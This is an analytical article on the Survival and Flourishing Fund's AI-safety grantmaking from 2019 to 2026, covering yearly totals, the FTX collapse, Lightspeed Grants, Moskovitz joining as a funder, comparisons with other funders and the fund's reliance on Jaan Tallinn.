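Tallinn gave far more in 2023 than in 2022, so the emergency grants were not just early spending from a fixed budget. The 2023 rounds came to about $42 million, more than twice the 2022 total. The table compares yearly sums of the totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round announcements with the rounded yearly figures reported for SFF.

| Year | Announced in SFF's rounds | Reported yearly figure |
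|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | $5 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | $20 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | $16 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $35 million |
| 2026 | $63.6 million (Main Round only) | – |

Both figures were lower in 2022 than in 2021. SFF had been growing very fast until then, and stopped growing in 2022, the one year the Future Fund was active.

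The lower figure for 2023 seems to leave out $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The $17 million gap for 2024 is harder to explain, but it probably reflects grants made outside the rounds, including those of a new Initiative Committee. The 2026 figure excludes three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which SFF expected to add $6–12 million.

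### The two rounds of 2023

The first full round after the collapse, 2023-H1, distributed $21 million, more than double the estimated $10 million. Some of the largest increases went to groups that SFF already knew. The Alignment Research Center received $2,179,000 in 2022, and its evaluations team, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, received $3,247,000 in 2023-H1. The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) went from $524,000 in the second round of 2022 to about $3.1 million in two grants. Even if FAR also received the Language Model Safety Fund's 2022 grant, its funding nearly tripled.

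These two organisations account for about a third of the growth between 2022-H2 and 2023-H1. Lightcone, Manifold Markets and Redwood Research were also repeat grantees. The lists do not show why any of them needed more. A group that had lost FTX money and one that was hiring because interest in AI had grown would both have asked for larger grants.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), 2023-H2 grants totaled $21.29 million, but SFF's own process recommended only $9.16 million of that, near the bottom of its $9–21 million estimate. Lightspeed Grants supplied $9.62 million. The remaining $2.51 million came from Speculation Grants that exceeded the round's recommendations and from a $1 million grant Tallinn made on his own to Max Tegmark's group at MIT. The S-Process had recommended $223,000 for that group.

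Lightcone Infrastructure ran Lightspeed Grants, with about five evaluators and Tallinn as the main funder. The application form was expected to take an hour or two, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023). Lightspeed and SFF had many of the same applicants, so Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF took them into account. SFF's Recommenders were therefore aiming at a combined total, which helps explain SFF's low figure.

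Lightspeed was the part of Tallinn's giving most like the Future Fund's small grants. Of its roughly 95 grants, more than 40 were for less than $50,000, and many went to projects listed under one person's surname. The smallest were $1,000. But the Future Fund had made far more small grants in four months.

SFF gave less in this round to the groups that both it and the Future Fund had supported in 2022. AI Impacts got $341,000, down from $546,000 the year before. Longview, Manifold and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute are not on the list, although SFF may have met their needs earlier in the year.

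### From 2024 to 2026

SFF moved to one main round a year in 2024. That year's round distributed $19.86 million, more than the estimated $5–15 million. A separate round gave $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would let AI chips enforce or verify limits on their own use.

The 2025 round totaled $34.92 million, well above the estimate of $10–20 million. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, a new kind of grant that Tallinn pays only if other people donate too. The remaining amount, about $25 million, did not depend on other donors.

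The 2026 Main Round was much bigger again, at $63.64 million compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. It had a second Funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list adds up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including $9.0 million in matching pledges, and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share was slightly smaller than his 2025 total, so all of the growth came from Moskovitz. Tallinn alone would still have exceeded the estimate SFF published when he was the only Funder it named. The grant list does not explain why Moskovitz joined.

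Moskovitz's money seems to have replaced Tallinn's at some groups. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, got $754,000 from Tallinn in 2025. In 2026 it got $31,000 from him and $896,000 from Moskovitz. Tallinn's funding for Lightcone fell by about half, to $671,000, while Moskovitz gave it $3,011,000. This left Tallinn with more for other applicants, such as Oath Technologies ($2,732,000) and PauseAI Global ($1,017,000), which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

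### Did SFF fill the gap that FTX left?

In dollars, SFF filled a small part of the gap left by the Future Fund. SFF's announced total rose by about $24 million between 2022 and 2023, while the Future Fund had committed about $160 million in less than a year. The comparison is more favorable to SFF for AI alone, but the Future Fund had put $20 million into AI in four months, and some of SFF's increase went to other causes.

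FTX's collapse may have caused the increase. Recommenders in the S-Process could raise their curves for groups that had lost FTX money, and Tallinn had doubled the Speculation Grant budgets explicitly because of the collapse. The dip in 2022 would also make sense if the Future Fund's money had made Tallinn's less necessary for a while.

SFF's estimates are cautious, so 2023-H1 doubling its estimate is weaker evidence of a response to the FTX collapse than it looks. SFF exceeded the top of its estimated range by about 20 per cent in both 2020 rounds, before the Future Fund existed. It did so again by 75 per cent in 2025 and by more than 100 per cent in 2026, long after the shock of the collapse had passed.

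Interest in AI is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from FTX's collapse. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy, so any round in 2023 came after both events. Some grants on the 2023-H2 list fit the ChatGPT explanation better, including grants to two campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI and $250,000 to the Campaign for Responsible AI. The new organizations Apollo Research and Palisade Research also received substantial grants. These applicants were not replacing a lost FTX grant, though some might have applied to the Future Fund if it had survived.

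Tallinn reported $44 million in endpoint grants in 2023, up from $23 million in 2022. His pledge, which tied his minimum giving to ether's lowest price of the year, explains little of that jump, because it required only about $24 million in 2023. The pledge may have mattered more in 2024, when ether's higher price raised the minimum to about $42 million and he gave $51 million. The pledge ended that year, but SFF's main round still grew by three-quarters in 2025.

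Tallinn's wealth is a more likely explanation for the later years. In 2021 he led the first large investment round in Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and the company's value has risen greatly since. But being able to give more does not mean he would, and he has not published accounts that would show how closely his giving follows his wealth.

Judging by the dates, FTX's collapse probably explains the faster grants in late 2022 and some of the growth in early 2023, but very little of what happened from 2025 onwards.

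### SFF beside other funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for AI safety funding, based mostly on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | For 2025, published grants from two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Money it directed; the 2026 figure doubles the first half of the year |
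| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | The whole 2025 round, including grants unrelated to AI; for 2026, the middle of SFF's forecast |

According to the bulletin, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, paid out about $3 million, less than it used to. The figures partly overlap because some funders give to others on the list. Coefficient's 2025 figure is probably too low because it omits unpublished grants.

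SFF gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2025. Its 2026 round was twice what the bulletin expected, but if Coefficient reaches $1 billion, SFF's share will be even smaller. Redwood Research's funding shows the change in scale. SFF granted it $1,274,000 in 2022, and by 2026 it was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

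Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025 alone totaled two and a half times what the Future Fund had committed across all its causes. The field has therefore replaced the funding it lost in the FTX collapse, mostly with money that did not come through SFF.

### Changes in procedure

SFF made Speculation Grants the normal way into a round. Applicants now need one to be sure that the Recommenders will consider them, though a Recommender can still add an application directly. SFF says that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The scheme has grown to about 40 volunteers with $20 million, double the people and money it had in December 2022. In 2025 many of these grants were for only $10,000 to $40,000, so they served partly to get applicants into the round.

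The filter has not solved the shortage of time that Zvi Mowshowitz complained about in 2021. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the 2026 Recommenders still faced more than 200 applications and that the process "was clearly breaking down". SFF expects each Recommender to work about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if they read them all. Mowshowitz spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer. But he found the applicants better than before, and would happily have given his choices far more money.

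The Initiative Committee, which started in 2024, makes grants without waiting for applications. It consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, according to a copy of SFF's home page on the Longterm Wiki.

SFF also split its Recommenders into three tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a Main Track; a Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power; and a Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people. In 2025 SFF expected each specialised track to recommend $2–4 million, but the Freedom Recommenders recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness Recommenders $1.8 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Recommenders could fund applicants from any track, and many did.

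The 2025 round also added a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which used the average of everyone's curves. It favours groups that several people like moderately, which the S-Process otherwise tends to miss. For example, it recommended $676,000 of FAR's $919,000, while no track recommended more than $170,000 for FAR. But it allocated only about a tenth of the round's money, so one enthusiast could still secure a large grant for a group.

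### Dependence on one donor

The FTX collapse showed how badly a field can suffer when it loses a single fortune. SFF's grantees faced a milder version of the same risk, because a change in Tallinn's wealth, health or opinions could affect all of them at once. The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk charity that Tallinn helped to found, was also a Funder in 2023-H2 and gave about $1.5 million to four groups.

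SFF has responded mainly with matching pledges. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1,607,000 included a matching pledge of $1,392,000. To collect the full pledge, the institute would have to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere if Tallinn matched donations one to one, or $464,000 if he added three dollars for every outside dollar. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-Process because their grants were expected to bring in outside money.

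Matching pledges give charities a reason to look for other donors, but some of those donors would have given anyway. The pledges are also least reliable in a crisis, because a charity whose other funders disappeared, as the Future Fund did, would lose Tallinn's match along with their donations.

SFF also recommends grants for other donors to fund. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants beyond what Tallinn had paid for. Lightcone has opened the S-Process itself to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) planned rounds every three months and expected $15–25 million for the first. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million.

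Moskovitz's entry matters to SFF because nearly half of the 2026 money came from someone other than Tallinn. If he stays, some grantees might be protected from a bad year for Tallinn. But Tallinn is the only funder of 45 of the 115 entries on the 2026 list, including those for the AI Futures Project and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The field as a whole gains less, because Moskovitz was already its largest source of money through Coefficient. A group that receives grants from both Coefficient and SFF may now have fewer independent donors than it appears to. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a collapse in that company's value could hurt both of SFF's Funders at once.
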